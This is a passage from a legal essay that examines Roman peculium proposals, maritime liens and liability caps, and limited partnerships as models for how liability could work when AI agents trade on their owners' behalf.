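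### The objection from slavery

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, finds the Roman comparison interesting but thinks long-discarded slave law is not the strongest foundation for a modern rule. Legislatures can already create limited funds, and the Roman precedent does not show that they should.

Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, had already answered part of this concern. She calls slavery immoral and argues that lawyers can learn from the Roman jurists' analysis without defending the institution or reviving its remedies. Pagallo's (2018) point that a fund needs no personality is also relevant, because Chesterman discusses the peculium as an argument for making AI a legal person. Both replies are fair, but neither gives a reason to adopt the fund, and Chesterman is right about that. Katz's register would work equally well without the Roman precedent, and Katz himself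 compares the register to the British records of cars and their insurers.

Chesterman would rather strengthen existing rules on liability and agency, make code traceable and require financial security for potential harm. Like Katz's backed fund, compulsory security ensures that claimants can collect at least a certain sum, but a peculium also caps the owner's liability at that sum. A legislature could require the security without granting the cap.

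### An agent with nothing to save for

Software has no incentive comparable to a slave's hope of buying his freedom. Katz concedes that it is hard to see how the Roman incentives could apply to agents, and Heine and Quintavalla accept that legal incentives can influence producers and programmers but not the AI itself.

The owner therefore has to be the careful one, and a cap on liability gives the owner less reason to be. Suppose an agent can follow a trading strategy with an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $50,000. The strategy loses $10,000 on average, so an owner who bore every loss would avoid it. If the owner's losses are limited to a $10,000 fund, the owner has an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $10,000, and makes $10,000 on average. The agent's creditors bear the other $40,000 when the strategy fails, so they lose $20,000 on average.

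Under Katz's scheme, the institution behind the fund would charge more for a reckless agent, and counterparties could check the fund before dealing with the agent. This is only a partial answer, because the institution has promised just $10,000 and has little reason to care about the other $40,000 of a $50,000 loss.

### The owner's other creditors

Hansmann and colleagues criticized the Roman peculium because the master's personal creditors could reach it. A digital peculium has the same weakness if the money stays in the owner's name, as it does in Izumo's version. Izumo would make owners liable for deliberately withdrawing money at a bad time for creditors, but that would not stop the owner's landlord from seizing the account for unpaid rent.

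Suppose a supplier is owed $25,000 and the agent's account holds $10,000. If the owner is solvent, the supplier recovers $25,000 under full liability but only $10,000 with the fund. If the owner is insolvent, has no assets except the account and also owes a landlord $30,000, sharing the account in proportion to the debts gives the supplier about $4,500 under full liability and no more than that with the fund. So the fund never makes this supplier better off and sometimes makes it much worse off. This is a serious problem for the claim that counterparties would know what stands behind a deal, because they need to know the minimum they could recover and would know only the maximum.

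Katz's version may avoid this problem, because the landlord has nothing to seize if an insurer promises to pay counterparties directly. But Katz does not say whether his ring-fence would keep out the owner's personal creditors, and an ordinary deposit in the owner's name would not keep them out.

### Escrow, trusts and separate accounts

Izumo's account cannot put money beyond the owner's reach, but two existing legal arrangements, the escrow and the trust, can. In an escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. In a trust, a trustee holds it for other people, who could be the agent's suppliers. The details vary between countries.

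*Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, a Digital Bytes newsletter with diagrams from the firm London Digital Escrow, proposes an "AI peculium" made up of a segregated wallet, a signed mandate, spending limits and insurance. The newsletter is sympathetic to the idea but warns that a separate wallet does not by itself settle who is liable, and that ring-fencing would not automatically exclude claims for fraud or negligence.

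| Arrangement | Protects the money from the owner's creditors? | Caps what the owner owes? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Usually not | No |
| Escrow | Largely, while the conditions for release are open | No |
| Trust for the agent's creditors | Usually, if the owner has really given the money up | No |
| Contract term limiting claims to the fund | No | Yes, against those who agreed |
| Digital peculium as Izumo describes it | No | Yes, against those who dealt with the agent |

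A trust combined with a contract term would give a willing shop and supplier nearly everything a digital peculium would, and better protection from the landlord. It would not help two agents that meet once and trade within a second unless a platform had arranged it beforehand, which would again confine the agents to a closed platform. A statute could give every registered agent both a cap and a protected fund without anyone having to negotiate them. This seems the best argument for legislation, but it is much narrower than the claim that owners will face ruin without it.

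### What the shop would owe

Suppose Izumo's rules covered software and applied to the shop's agent, with its $10,000 account. The supplier could check the balance, so the cap would limit its $25,000 claim to $10,000. But if the shop keeps the goods, it has gained from the deal, as James gained from his engine, and the supplier could probably recover what the goods are worth to the shop, perhaps the full $25,000. The cap would save the shop the whole $15,000 only if the goods were worth no more than $10,000 to it or if it gave them back.

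The stranger could still claim all $40,000 for the damaged website under the ordinary rules. Izumo's cap applies to people who deal with the robot, and Katz discusses only liability on contracts. Pagallo thinks a fund could cover some accidents, such as those of driverless cars, but he keeps other rules for negligence and strict liability. Under Izumo's terms, the shop would therefore pay between $50,000 and $65,000, compared with $65,000 if its agent had no fund.

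## Ships sued in their own name and the owner's limit of liability

Proposals for a digital peculium mostly leave strangers to the ordinary rules on liability. Maritime law has special rules for them. If a ship runs down someone's boat, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage, even if nobody can find the shipowner. But the shipowner can ask a court to limit what he owes for the accident, and the limit binds the boat's owner, who never agreed to it.

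Claimants reach the ship through an action in rem, a claim against a thing instead of a person. (It is unrelated to the Roman *actio de in rem verso*.) The cap on the owner's liability comes from separate statutes and treaties. Suppose a careless crew causes $9 million of damage with a ship worth $5 million. An action in rem lets the victims collect $5 million from the ship, and they can still sue the owner personally for the other $4 million. If the owner succeeds in limiting his liability to the ship's value, the victims cannot recover that $4 million.

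### Arrest and sale

A claim for collision damage, salvage or a crew's unpaid wages attaches to the ship as soon as the events that give rise to it happen. The attachment, called a maritime lien, needs no registration and follows the ship to a new owner. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, names *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851) as the leading case. After a steamer collided with another vessel, the steamer's owner sold it to a buyer who knew nothing of the claim. The victims could still enforce their claim against the steamer.

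To enforce a lien, the claimant asks a court to arrest the ship. An officer of the court serves the papers on board, and the ship cannot leave port. An idle ship still costs its owner wages, port charges and lost earnings, so most owners get a bank or insurer to guarantee payment of any judgment. The court then releases the ship, and the claimant relies on the guarantee instead. If no one comes forward, the court sells the ship. The sale clears all earlier liens and mortgages, so bidders pay more, and the creditors claim against the price.

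Countries rank the claims differently, but crews and collision victims usually come before a bank with a mortgage. Suppose a ship sells for $5 million after costs. Its owner owes $200,000 to the crew, $4 million to a collision victim, $3 million to the mortgage bank and $1 million to a builder who worked on the owner's house. The crew and the victim recover everything, the bank gets the remaining $800,000, and the builder gets nothing from the ship. If a company in liquidation owned a factory instead of a ship, the bank with the mortgage would normally come first, and an accident victim would share whatever was left with the other unsecured creditors.

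### The ship as wrongdoer

American judges have gone furthest in treating the ship itself as the defendant. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the captain of an armed brig had attacked several ships on a voyage from New York to Mexico. Its owners had neither ordered nor known about the attacks. The Supreme Court still let the government confiscate the brig under a statute against piracy, though the owners kept the cargo. Justice Story described the ship as the offender, but he justified taking it on practical grounds, as the only adequate way to suppress such attacks or compensate the victims.

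*The China* (1868) applied the same idea to an ordinary collision. New York law required the steamship China to use a local pilot when it left the harbor, and the pilot's mistake caused it to hit a brig. An employer is usually liable for employees' mistakes because he chose them and can control them. This owner had not been free to choose, but the Court still held the ship liable. In another case, in 1901, it held that the owner of a ship under a compulsory pilot was not personally liable for the pilot's mistakes. So if such a ship was worth $2 million and did $3 million of damage, the victim could collect $2 million from the ship but could not collect the rest from the owner. This resembles the Roman rule that a master could surrender a slave who had injured someone instead of paying for the harm.

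*Leshem on Ships as Legal Persons* (Ernst, 2026) reports a different explanation of the idea's origin. The legal scholar Ela Leshem argues that nineteenth-century American judges drew on a long habit of personifying ships in literature and culture. That habit may explain why the language came easily to them, but it does not show that they would have reached different results without it. Story's practical reason would apply even to a thing that had never been personified.

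English judges came to see the ship's role as a matter of procedure. Lord Steyn, whose account Cremean quotes, traced that role to a rivalry between courts. The common law courts used writs of prohibition to stop the Admiralty Court from hearing claims against people, but the writs did not cover claims against ships. Admiralty lawyers therefore had reason to insist that the ship was the defendant. By the 1890s the rivalry was over, and the House of Lords remarked in *The Castlegate* (1893) that a maritime lien could attach to a ship only for a sum that its owner personally owed.

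Lord Steyn took this view to its conclusion in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998). A fire had damaged a cargo of munitions bound for India. The Indian government won a small claim against the shipowner in an Indian court, then sued in rem in England for most of its loss. An English statute bars a second lawsuit between the same parties over the same matter. India argued that it had sued the owner the first time and a ship the second time. Lord Steyn held that an action in rem is in reality an action against the owner, so India lost the larger claim.

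Cremean thinks English law went wrong in *The Castlegate* and that Australia, which followed the decision, should stop following it. He points to older English cases that allowed a lien even though a charterer controlled the ship, and to an Australian judge, Allsop, who replied to Lord Steyn in 2006 that the action is "against the ship" when it begins. Allsop worried that claimants would lose a reliable way to collect if they also had to establish the owner's personal liability.

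In most collisions the disagreement makes no difference, because the owner employs the crew and is liable on either view. It matters when someone else operates the ship. Even then, the cases that favor liability limit it. Cremean quotes Lord Justice Scrutton, who in 1922 required that someone possessing the ship with the owner's permission be liable. Otherwise a thief could burden a stolen ship with debts.

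### Cargo contracts that the owner never made

*In Defense of Unpopular Virtues* (Davies, 2000) defends the American approach as efficient. Often one firm owns a ship and another charters it, finds the cargo and issues the bills of lading, which record the terms of carriage. Davies explains that American courts assume the ship ratifies these bills when it finishes loading the cargo. A cargo owner can then sue the ship for breach of a contract to which the shipowner was not a party. Unlike ratification in ordinary agency law, this does not require the shipowner's actual assent.

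Suppose seawater ruins $500,000 of coffee, and the cargo owner cannot tell whether the shipowner, the charterer or a subcharterer was responsible. The cargo owner arrests the ship. The shipowner pays and then claims the money back from the charterer under the contract between them. Davies argues that this puts the liability on the people best able to work out who should finally bear it, and that it suits modern shipping better than the rule in countries that have rejected personification of the ship.

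Critics object that the owner may lose a valuable ship over someone else's promise, and that calling the ship the defendant does not change who bears the loss. If the charterer is bankrupt, the shipowner loses the $500,000, even though the cargo owner chose to deal with the charterer and could have asked about its finances. Davies has the better argument when a cargo owner cannot easily find out who runs the ship, since the shipowner selected the charterer. But a legislature could make shipowners liable for the charterer's contracts, up to the value of the ship, without relying on the fiction that a ship can ratify a contract.

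### Limiting liability by value or by tonnage

The American cap dates from the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which Congress passed partly to help American shipowners compete with British ones. The owner owes no more than the value of the ship and the freight it has earned, measured after the voyage. To use the Act, the owner asks a federal court to gather all the claims into one case and provides money or security for the capped amount. If the claimants show that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the loss, the owner must show, to keep the cap, that the fault lay outside his "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that he took no part in it and neither knew nor should have known about it. For a company, courts look at what its senior managers knew.

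Measuring the ship's value after the accident can leave the smallest funds for the worst accidents. After the Titanic sank in 1912, little remained except some lifeboats and the money that passengers and shippers had paid for the voyage. The owner proposed a limit of about $92,000, against claims of more than $16 million. In 1914 the Supreme Court decided that the British company could invoke the American Act. English law would have set the limit at £15 per ton of the ship, or roughly $3 million. The claimants settled in 1916 for about $664,000, or about 4% of their claims.

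American owners also keep the insurance money for the lost ship, because the Supreme Court held in 1886 that insurance is not part of the fund. After a fire on the liner Morro Castle, Congress amended the Act in 1935 to require a minimum fund for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships. The minimum is now $420 per ton.

Many other countries set the limit by the size of the ship under a 1976 convention. IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, explains in its summary *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* that the convention has separate limits for deaths and injuries and for property. Steamship Mutual's *The 1996 Protocol to the 1976 Limitation Convention (1996 LLMC)* (1997) gives the higher property limits under a later protocol. They start at 1 million SDR for ships of up to 2,000 tons and add 400 SDR for each additional ton up to 30,000. The SDR is the International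 Monetary Fund's unit of account and is worth somewhat more than a dollar. The limit for a ship of 10,000 tons was therefore 4.2 million SDR, regardless of the ship's condition or whether it had sunk. The limits rose by about half in 2015.

In exchange for a larger fund, claimants have almost no chance of breaking the limit. They must prove that the owner personally caused the loss, either intentionally or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. In March 2025 the containership Solong struck an anchored tanker off the English coast, and one of the Solong's crew died. A British court convicted the captain of manslaughter. But in May 2026 the Admiralty Court let the owners limit their liability to around $20 million for all the claimants, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation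 in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* (2026). The judge found that the tanker's side had no realistic prospect of proving the owners personally at fault to the degree required.

### The Dali and the Baltimore bridge

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within days the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. The ABA Journal's *Settlement reached in shipping crash that destroyed Baltimore’s Key Bridge* puts the cost of a new bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, about a hundred times as much.

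The companies have agreed to pay far more than the proposed limit. The ABA Journal reports that they settled with the federal government for over $100 million and agreed to pay Maryland's insurer $350 million. In May 2026 they settled with Maryland itself for $2.25 billion, more than 50 times the limit (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The state says it considered the companies' resources, including their available insurance, in deciding what to accept.

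The risk of losing the cap probably helps to explain these sums. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the limitation trial was to decide whether the companies had been negligent, whether the ship had been unseaworthy and whether the accident was within the companies' "fault or privity". Federal investigators had traced the blackout to a loose signal wire and called the disaster preventable. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Synergy, but not Grace Ocean, with offenses that included relying on an improper fuel pump and lying about it to investigators. Synergy denies the charges.

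The families of the dead workers settled in the last week of May for undisclosed sums, and on June 1 the judge, James Bredar, postponed the trial indefinitely before it began, according to the Associated Press' *Judge postpones civil trial over deadly collapse of Baltimore’s Key Bridge* (2026). The most expensive recent test of the 1851 Act has therefore produced no ruling on whether the owner and manager could use it to limit their liability.

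Most of the remaining claimants then lost for a different reason. On August 25 Bredar applied *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that denies recovery for economic losses from negligence unless the claimant's own property was physically damaged. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists longshoremen, a sugar company and a publisher among the losers. Claimants in the longshoremen's position recover nothing, however large the fund is. Baltimore can still claim for a damaged water main, Baltimore County can try to prove damage to its waterways and shoreline, and four cargo claims continue.

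Litigation has since moved to the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the owner's liability cap does not protect. Maryland intends to pursue its own claims against Hyundai. The ship's owner and manager have sued Hyundai and asked a federal appeals court to revive their case after a judge dismissed it, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. They may also get back part of the $2.25 billion under the Maryland settlement, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

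The 1976 convention would not have given Maryland a much larger fund. For a ship the size of the Dali, about 95,000 tons, the current property limit would be about 44 million SDR, or roughly $60 million. More importantly, the claimants in Baltimore had a reasonable chance of breaking the limit. Under the convention's stricter test, Grace Ocean would have had much less reason to settle for billions.

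### An early form of company

In *The Sea Corporation*, Anderson (2023) treats maritime liens and limited liability as parts of a single system. He argues that merchant ships had all the main features of a modern corporation before corporations were generally available. Investors held transferable shares in a ship, appointed its managers and had limited liability. The maritime lien provided entity shielding, since a supplier or collision victim could collect from the ship ahead of the owners' personal creditors.

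On this point the ship worked better than the Roman peculium, which failed Hansmann and colleagues' test because the master's lenders could claim its assets. A merchant who supplied rope to a ship did not need to investigate every investor's private debts. Anderson also thinks the priority that maritime law gives employees and accident victims over contract creditors could offer lessons for modern company law.

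Anderson found no evidence that corporations descended from ships, and he treats the independent development of similar features as a sign that they are efficient. The argument is convincing for the lien, which courts developed over centuries to deal with the problem of credit in distant ports. It is weaker for the cap on liability. Anderson says the features emerged mostly through private arrangements, but English and American shipowners got important parts of their protection from legislatures, in 1734 and 1851. A cap obtained by lobbying may have benefited shipowners without being efficient.

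### Agents that outlive their owners

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the ship model to AI agents in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. Other agents may have owners hidden behind shell companies, or code written by many unconnected programmers. They expect such agents to become common, though they argue from hypothetical cases.

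Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor fails when the sponsor dies or disappears. Ships, they argue, posed the same problem, because their owners were often abroad or hard to identify, and maritime law solved it by making the ship answerable. A court could likewise give judgment against an agent, seize its operating funds and "arrest" its software. If agents had to register before they could trade, the court could also revoke the registration. None of this depends on the agent being conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a legislature can divide up, so an agent could be sued without having a right to vote.

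The comparison with ships works best for the agent's money. If an ownerless agent holds $10,000 in a wallet and has caused $40,000 of damage, a victim is better off recovering $10,000 than nothing. The victim also benefits if a court can have the agent shut down. Neither remedy requires the agent to be a legal person. *The Malek Adhel* rested on a statute that let the government take a ship, and a similar statute could let courts take a wallet. The English view that the action is really against the owner is less helpful here, because the agent has no owner.

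The software is much harder to treat as a ship. There is only one Dali, and its owner cannot use it while it is under arrest. An agent's operator can start another copy on a different server within minutes. The operator would lose very little from an arrest, and would spend less by abandoning the arrested copy than by getting a guarantee from an insurer. A court could not raise much from a sale either. Anyone can download an agent built from public code, so its buyer would not get the exclusive use that a ship's buyer gets. If the agent relies on a commercial language model, the model belongs to the company that runs it, and a court could hardly sell that model to pay claims against one customer's agent.

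That leaves the account, any prepaid computing time and perhaps a username with good reviews. A lien on these would be weaker than a lien on a ship. The lien on a ship follows it to a new owner, and a buyer can check beforehand whether the ship has been in a collision. An agent can spend its balance in seconds with hundreds of sellers who don't know a claim exists, and making them all return the money would harm commerce.

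Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself to escape a penalty with a "phoenix company", which a debtor sets up to continue a failed business without its debts. Their remedies include permanent identities, records of which agent created which, and a deposit that the agent forfeits if it does harm. Under their proposal, the companies behind the main language models would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials.

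These measures might make a registration worth seizing, but only if replacing it is expensive. If a new registration costs $100, no operator will pay a $40,000 judgment to keep the old one. If registration requires a $50,000 deposit, the victim can collect the full $40,000 from it. The deposit then serves the same purpose as the hull in a suit against a ship, and the law could require it from the operator without making the agent a defendant. Shipowners also separate their assets, for example by putting each ship in its own company, but each company still owns a ship that a claimant can seize.

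Ships also differ from agents in that a human makes the mistakes. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1819 that a vessel "acts and speaks by the master", and in every collision case above the court could ask whether a captain or pilot had been careless. An ownerless agent may do harm without any human being careless at the time. A court would then need a standard for judging the agent's own conduct, which maritime law does not supply. Davies's argument about cargo applies to agents more easily. When one company supplies an agent's model, another adapts it and a third runs it, a customer may not know whom to sue. Letting the customer collect from a fund first, while the companies argue over who ultimately pays, makes sense for the same reason as in the case of the spoiled coffee.

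### Treating the shop's account as a ship

The shop's agent has $10,000 in its account, owes a supplier $25,000 and has done $40,000 of damage to a stranger's website. If the law only gave both creditors a lien on the account, the shop would still have to pay $65,000, because an action in rem does not cap what a liable owner owes. The lien would matter only if the shop went bankrupt or disappeared. The stranger, like a collision victim, would then probably rank first and take the whole $10,000, leaving nothing in the account for the supplier or the shop's other creditors, such as its landlord.

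A cap like the one in the 1851 Act could reduce the shop's total bill to $10,000. The shop would first have to show that the fault was outside its privity or knowledge. That might be fairly easy for a small business that bought a standard agent and had no warning of trouble, but much harder for one that had seen the agent overload other websites. American courts also refuse to limit an owner's liability on contracts he made personally, so the supplier could recover in full if the shop's manager had approved the order.

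A cap based on the 1976 convention would limit claims for damage but not claims for the price of supplies, so the shop would owe the supplier the full $25,000. Software has no tonnage to base the limit on, but suppose a statute set it at $20,000 for damage by an agent of this kind. The stranger would recover $20,000 of the $40,000, and the shop would pay $45,000 in total. Izumo's digital peculium does the reverse, capping the supplier's claim but not the stranger's.

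A fixed sum would at least protect the stranger from the problem the Titanic's passengers faced. If the agent had wasted $9,500 before it damaged the website, a cap at the account's remaining value would leave the supplier and the stranger to share $500.

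## Limited partnerships and why passive partners received a cap

A shipowner can limit his liability even though he appoints the captain and takes the profit. The limited partnership also has roots in sea trade, but it capped the liability of investors who let a general partner run the business. In exchange, the business's creditors could pursue the general partner, who owed its debts without limit.

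### One voyage under a commenda

In the Middle Ages, merchants in Genoa, Venice and other Mediterranean ports financed voyages with a contract called the commenda. An investor stayed home and advanced money or goods. A merchant took them abroad, traded, and brought back the capital and a share of the profit. An investor who supplied all the capital usually took three quarters of the profit, and the merchant kept the rest.

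Suppose an investor advances £100 and the merchant comes home with £160. The investor gets back his £100 plus £45 of the profit, and the merchant keeps £15. If the ship sinks, the investor loses £100 and the merchant has worked for nothing. If the merchant had also bought £50 of pepper on credit before the ship sank, the seller could pursue only the merchant, because the seller's contract was with him. The investor would still lose only his £100.

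In another common version, the merchant put in a third of the capital and split the profit equally with the investor. He still received a quarter of the profit on the investor's money. If the investor supplies £100, the merchant £50, and the profit is £60, the merchant's own money earns £20 and the investor's earns £40. A quarter of that £40 is £10, so the merchant ends up with £30, half the profit.

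Macmillan's *Contract for a Trading Venture* reproduces an agreement of this kind. Two traveling partners, Embrone and Alberto, added £6 and £2 of their own to other people's money. They kept all the profit on their own £8 and a quarter of the profit on the rest. Their backers included a tanner and Pietro Bonfante's mother. Investors like these had little chance of supervising a trader overseas or preventing his bad debts, which is a good reason not to make them pay those debts.

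They also had little chance of catching a merchant who lied about his profits. If the merchant in the first example comes home with £160 but admits to only £120, he hands over £115 instead of £145. A lender who is owed a fixed sum does not have this problem. That may be one reason why debt, not the commenda, financed trade on the frontiers of the trading economy, as Dean V. Williamson concluded from a study of 1,633 maritime contracts. An AI agent's backers would be better able than the tanner to catch false reports, because a payment system can record every transaction.

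### From France to New York

The French société en commandite applied the same division of roles to a continuing business. One partner managed the firm and was liable for all its debts, while the other put in a fixed sum and risked only that sum, provided he stayed out of management. A royal ordinance recognized the form in the 1670s, and Napoleon's Commercial Code of 1807 helped spread it through Europe. In the early nineteenth century, many French firms chose it because forming a corporation required the government's permission.

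A New York publisher brought out an English translation of the French code in 1814. In 1822, New York became the first of many common law states to authorize limited partnerships. Until then, anyone who joined a New York partnership was liable for all its debts, even if he had only put up money. The new statute let "special partners" avoid this liability if they met strict conditions.

*Smith v. Argall*, a New York case from 1844, describes the formalities for forming a limited partnership. The partners had to sign a certificate and file it with a public official, along with a sworn statement that the special partner had paid his capital in cash. They also had to publish the terms of the partnership for at least six weeks in two newspapers. If they did not, the law treated the partnership as a general one. Suppose a special partner had put $10,000 into a firm that failed owing $60,000 more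 than it had. He would lose only his $10,000 if the notices had appeared, but otherwise the creditors could also pursue him for the $60,000.

Judges continued to enforce these conditions after a firm was formed. In *Fifth Avenue Bank v. Colgate* (1890), Bradley wrote that a special partner had to comply with the statute again when the partners renewed the firm. Parliament adopted similar rules for Britain in the *Limited Partnerships Act, 1907*. An unregistered limited partnership counted as a general one, and a limited partner who took back part of his contribution became liable for the firm's debts up to the amount withdrawn. An investor who contributed £20,000 and withdrew £5,000 could therefore still lose £20,000, the same as if he had withdrawn nothing.

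The conditions gave creditors some protection in exchange for the cap. The firm had cash to pay them, at least at the start. They could check the register and the newspapers to see which partners were fully liable for its debts. The general partner could lose his house if he borrowed recklessly, so he had good reason to be careful.

The ban on investors taking part in management, which American lawyers call the control rule, was meant to prevent two problems. A supplier who saw an investor giving orders might assume that the investor would pay the bills. And an investor who made the decisions but could lose only his contribution would be tempted to take excessive risks, as would the owner of an agent with a capped fund.

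Limited partnerships also protected the business from an investor's personal creditors better than the peculium did. Under the 1907 Act, a creditor can get a charge over a limited partner's share, but the other partners may not dissolve the firm because of it, and the limited partner cannot dissolve it by giving notice. A supplier therefore has much less reason to investigate a passive investor's private debts, though the general partner's finances still matter a great deal.

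### How the New York firms did

*The Limited Partnership in New York, 1822–1858* (Hilt and O'Banion, 2009) compares limited partnerships in New York City with ordinary ones. Its sources include the firms' mandatory registrations with the county clerk, city business directories and the ledgers of R. G. Dun, a credit-reporting company. Hilt and O'Banion found that a surprising number of firms used the new form, and that these firms had more capital than ordinary partnerships, failed less often and had fewer members who were related to each other. They conclude that the statute allowing limited partnerships probably led to investments that people would not otherwise have made.

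The finding about relatives supports that conclusion best. Under the old rule, someone who put $5,000 into another man's shop risked everything he owned, so it made sense to invest only with a brother or a son-in-law. The cap made it safer to back a talented stranger. The lower failure rate is harder to interpret. Extra capital helps a firm survive a bad year, but a wealthy investor may also be good at choosing firms that would have survived anyway.

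The managers in both groups had unlimited liability. The limited partnerships differed in having a passive investor whose liability was capped. The study is therefore good evidence for protecting investors in a business that someone else runs, but weak evidence for protecting a user who runs the business through an AI agent.

Passive investors gave up control in exchange for a cap on their liability. The Twentsche Bankvereeniging was a limited partnership founded in 1861 to serve Dutch textile firms. By 1910 it was almost twice the size of its main rival in Amsterdam. The founder's family had reserved the right to appoint the general partners. As the bank grew, the silent partners quarreled with them over capital, governance and the division of profits, and in 1917 the bank became a corporation.

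### How American states dropped the control rule

The Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes that American states can adopt. Its first act on limited partnerships, in 1916, made a limited partner liable like a general partner if "he takes part in the control of the business". The act did not define control, so investors could not be sure whether giving advice or voting to replace a manager would make them liable.

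The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Partnership Act (2001)* (2014) describes how the drafters narrowed the control rule before abolishing it in 2001. In 1976 they listed activities that did not count as control. They also made a limited partner who helped control the firm liable only to creditors who had dealt with the firm and actually knew of his role, unless that role was substantially the same as a general partner's, in which case he was liable to everyone. In 1985 they removed that exception and made him liable only to creditors who reasonably believed, because of his conduct, that he was a general partner.

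Suppose Ruth is a limited partner in a furniture business. She chooses the stock and sets the prices, which counts as control, while Tom, the general partner, does everything else. The business fails and Tom has no money. A timber supplier knew that Ruth helped run the firm but was only a limited partner. A van dealer reasonably thought she was a general partner because of how she behaved. One of the firm's vans hit a pedestrian.

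| Rule | Can the timber supplier collect from Ruth? | Can the van dealer? | Can the pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1976 act | Yes | Yes | Only if Ruth's role was substantially the same as Tom's |
| 1985 amendments | No | Yes | No |
| 2001 act | No | No | No |

The pedestrian lost the right to collect before the van dealer did. By 1985 the drafters were treating the control rule as protection for people who had been misled about who would pay, and a pedestrian has no belief about that before the accident. The rule no longer served its other purpose, which was to stop people from taking risks at others' expense. Even under the 2001 act, Ruth is liable for harm she personally causes, so her status as a limited partner does not protect her if she was driving the van.

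The Commission abolished the control rule to treat limited partners like shareholders and members of limited liability companies, who by 2001 could run a business without becoming liable for its debts. It called the rule an anachronism. Legal scholars had pressed for the change much earlier, including Basile (1985), who argued for abolition in *Limited Liability for Limited Partners* in the year of the second revision. *The Uniform Limited Partnership Act*, an article from a Suffolk University symposium, describes every uniform act since 1916 as an attempt to strengthen the limited partner's protection.

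Not all states have followed the 2001 act. In 2006, Kentucky adopted a law based on it, according to *The Uniform Limited Partnership Act (2001) Comes to Kentucky* (Vestal and Rutledge, 2016). New York, where American limited partnerships began, still has the 1985 version of the control rule in its section on *Liability to third parties*. Ruth would therefore owe the van dealer in New York but not in Kentucky.

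Investors had found ways around the rule even before it was abolished. The older safe harbors, listed in a Lumen Learning business law textbook, allowed a limited partner to be a director of a company that was the general partner. Ruth could therefore set up a company with $1,000, make it the general partner and run the furniture business as its director. The company would be liable for all the firm's debts, but creditors could collect only $1,000 from it.

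Some states also cap general partners' liability. Aaron Hall's *Limited Partnerships* explains that a Minnesota firm becomes a "limited liability limited partnership" by saying so in its certificate. In such a firm, no partner is liable for the firm's debts merely for being a partner, so the limited partners' cap no longer depends on a general partner having unlimited liability.

### What remains in the United Kingdom

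Britain kept the control rule. Under the current text of the *Limited Partnerships Act 1907*, a limited partner may inspect the books, look into the state of the business and advise the other partners. But one who takes part in management is liable for all debts the firm incurs during that time. In Ruth's case, the timber supplier, the van dealer and the pedestrian could all collect from her if their claims arose while she was helping to manage.

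In 2017 the government relaxed the rule for private investment funds by listing things that a limited partner may do without being treated as a manager. The list includes guaranteeing the fund's debts, approving its accounts, and taking part in decisions about who runs it from day to day. A limited partner may also help decide whether to approve a particular investment or loan, as long as the general partner or another appointed manager proposed it.

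The list draws a fairly practical line between approving someone else's plan and making one, though some cases would still be doubtful. For example, an investor who rejects nine proposals and approves the tenth has had a lot of influence over what the fund buys. Still, the list gives investors more certainty than the word "management" alone, and they can oversee a fund without risking everything they own.

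### The user as a managing partner

Someone who gives an AI agent $10,000 to trade for a profit has more control than the investor in a commenda had. Both supply money without doing the trading themselves, but the medieval investor could not change the merchant's orders once the ship was out of reach. The user writes the agent's instructions, can change them at any moment, sees what it is buying and can turn it off. Under the 1916 act or the British one, a court could easily decide that such a user was managing the business.

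A modern statute could use the British list of permitted acts as a guide to separating passive users from managers. A user who only approves or rejects purchases the agent proposes would be passive, while one who tells the agent what to buy, from whom and at what price would be a manager. Most people who use shopping agents give at least some of these instructions, so a strict control rule would leave few of them with a cap.

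A strict rule could also do harm, because a user who would lose the cap by intervening would have a reason to look away when an agent flooded a website with requests, much as a Roman master had when his slave traded. Any control rule for AI agents should therefore let users monitor an agent, veto its proposals and shut it down without losing the cap. It might even make the cap conditional on their doing so.

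The second difficulty is that an AI agent cannot fill the role of a general partner. A general partner has to be a person, and current law does not treat an AI agent as one. Changing the law would not help much, because the general partner's main value to creditors is personal wealth. If a firm owes $65,000 and has $10,000, a general partner with a $200,000 house can pay the missing $55,000. An agent that owns nothing outside the firm cannot pay any of it, and has no property of its own at risk to give it a reason to be careful.

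No one seems to have published a detailed plan for a limited partnership with an AI agent as general partner and its user as limited partner. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, comes closest. He argues that the law could make an AI a legal person once it acquires self-awareness, agency and a unique intelligence, and that it could then serve as a director, officer, partner, member or manager of a firm. But he is concerned with whether an AI could run a firm, and one that can may still have no money to cover its debts. The more developed proposals, such as the Delaware bill described by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, use companies.

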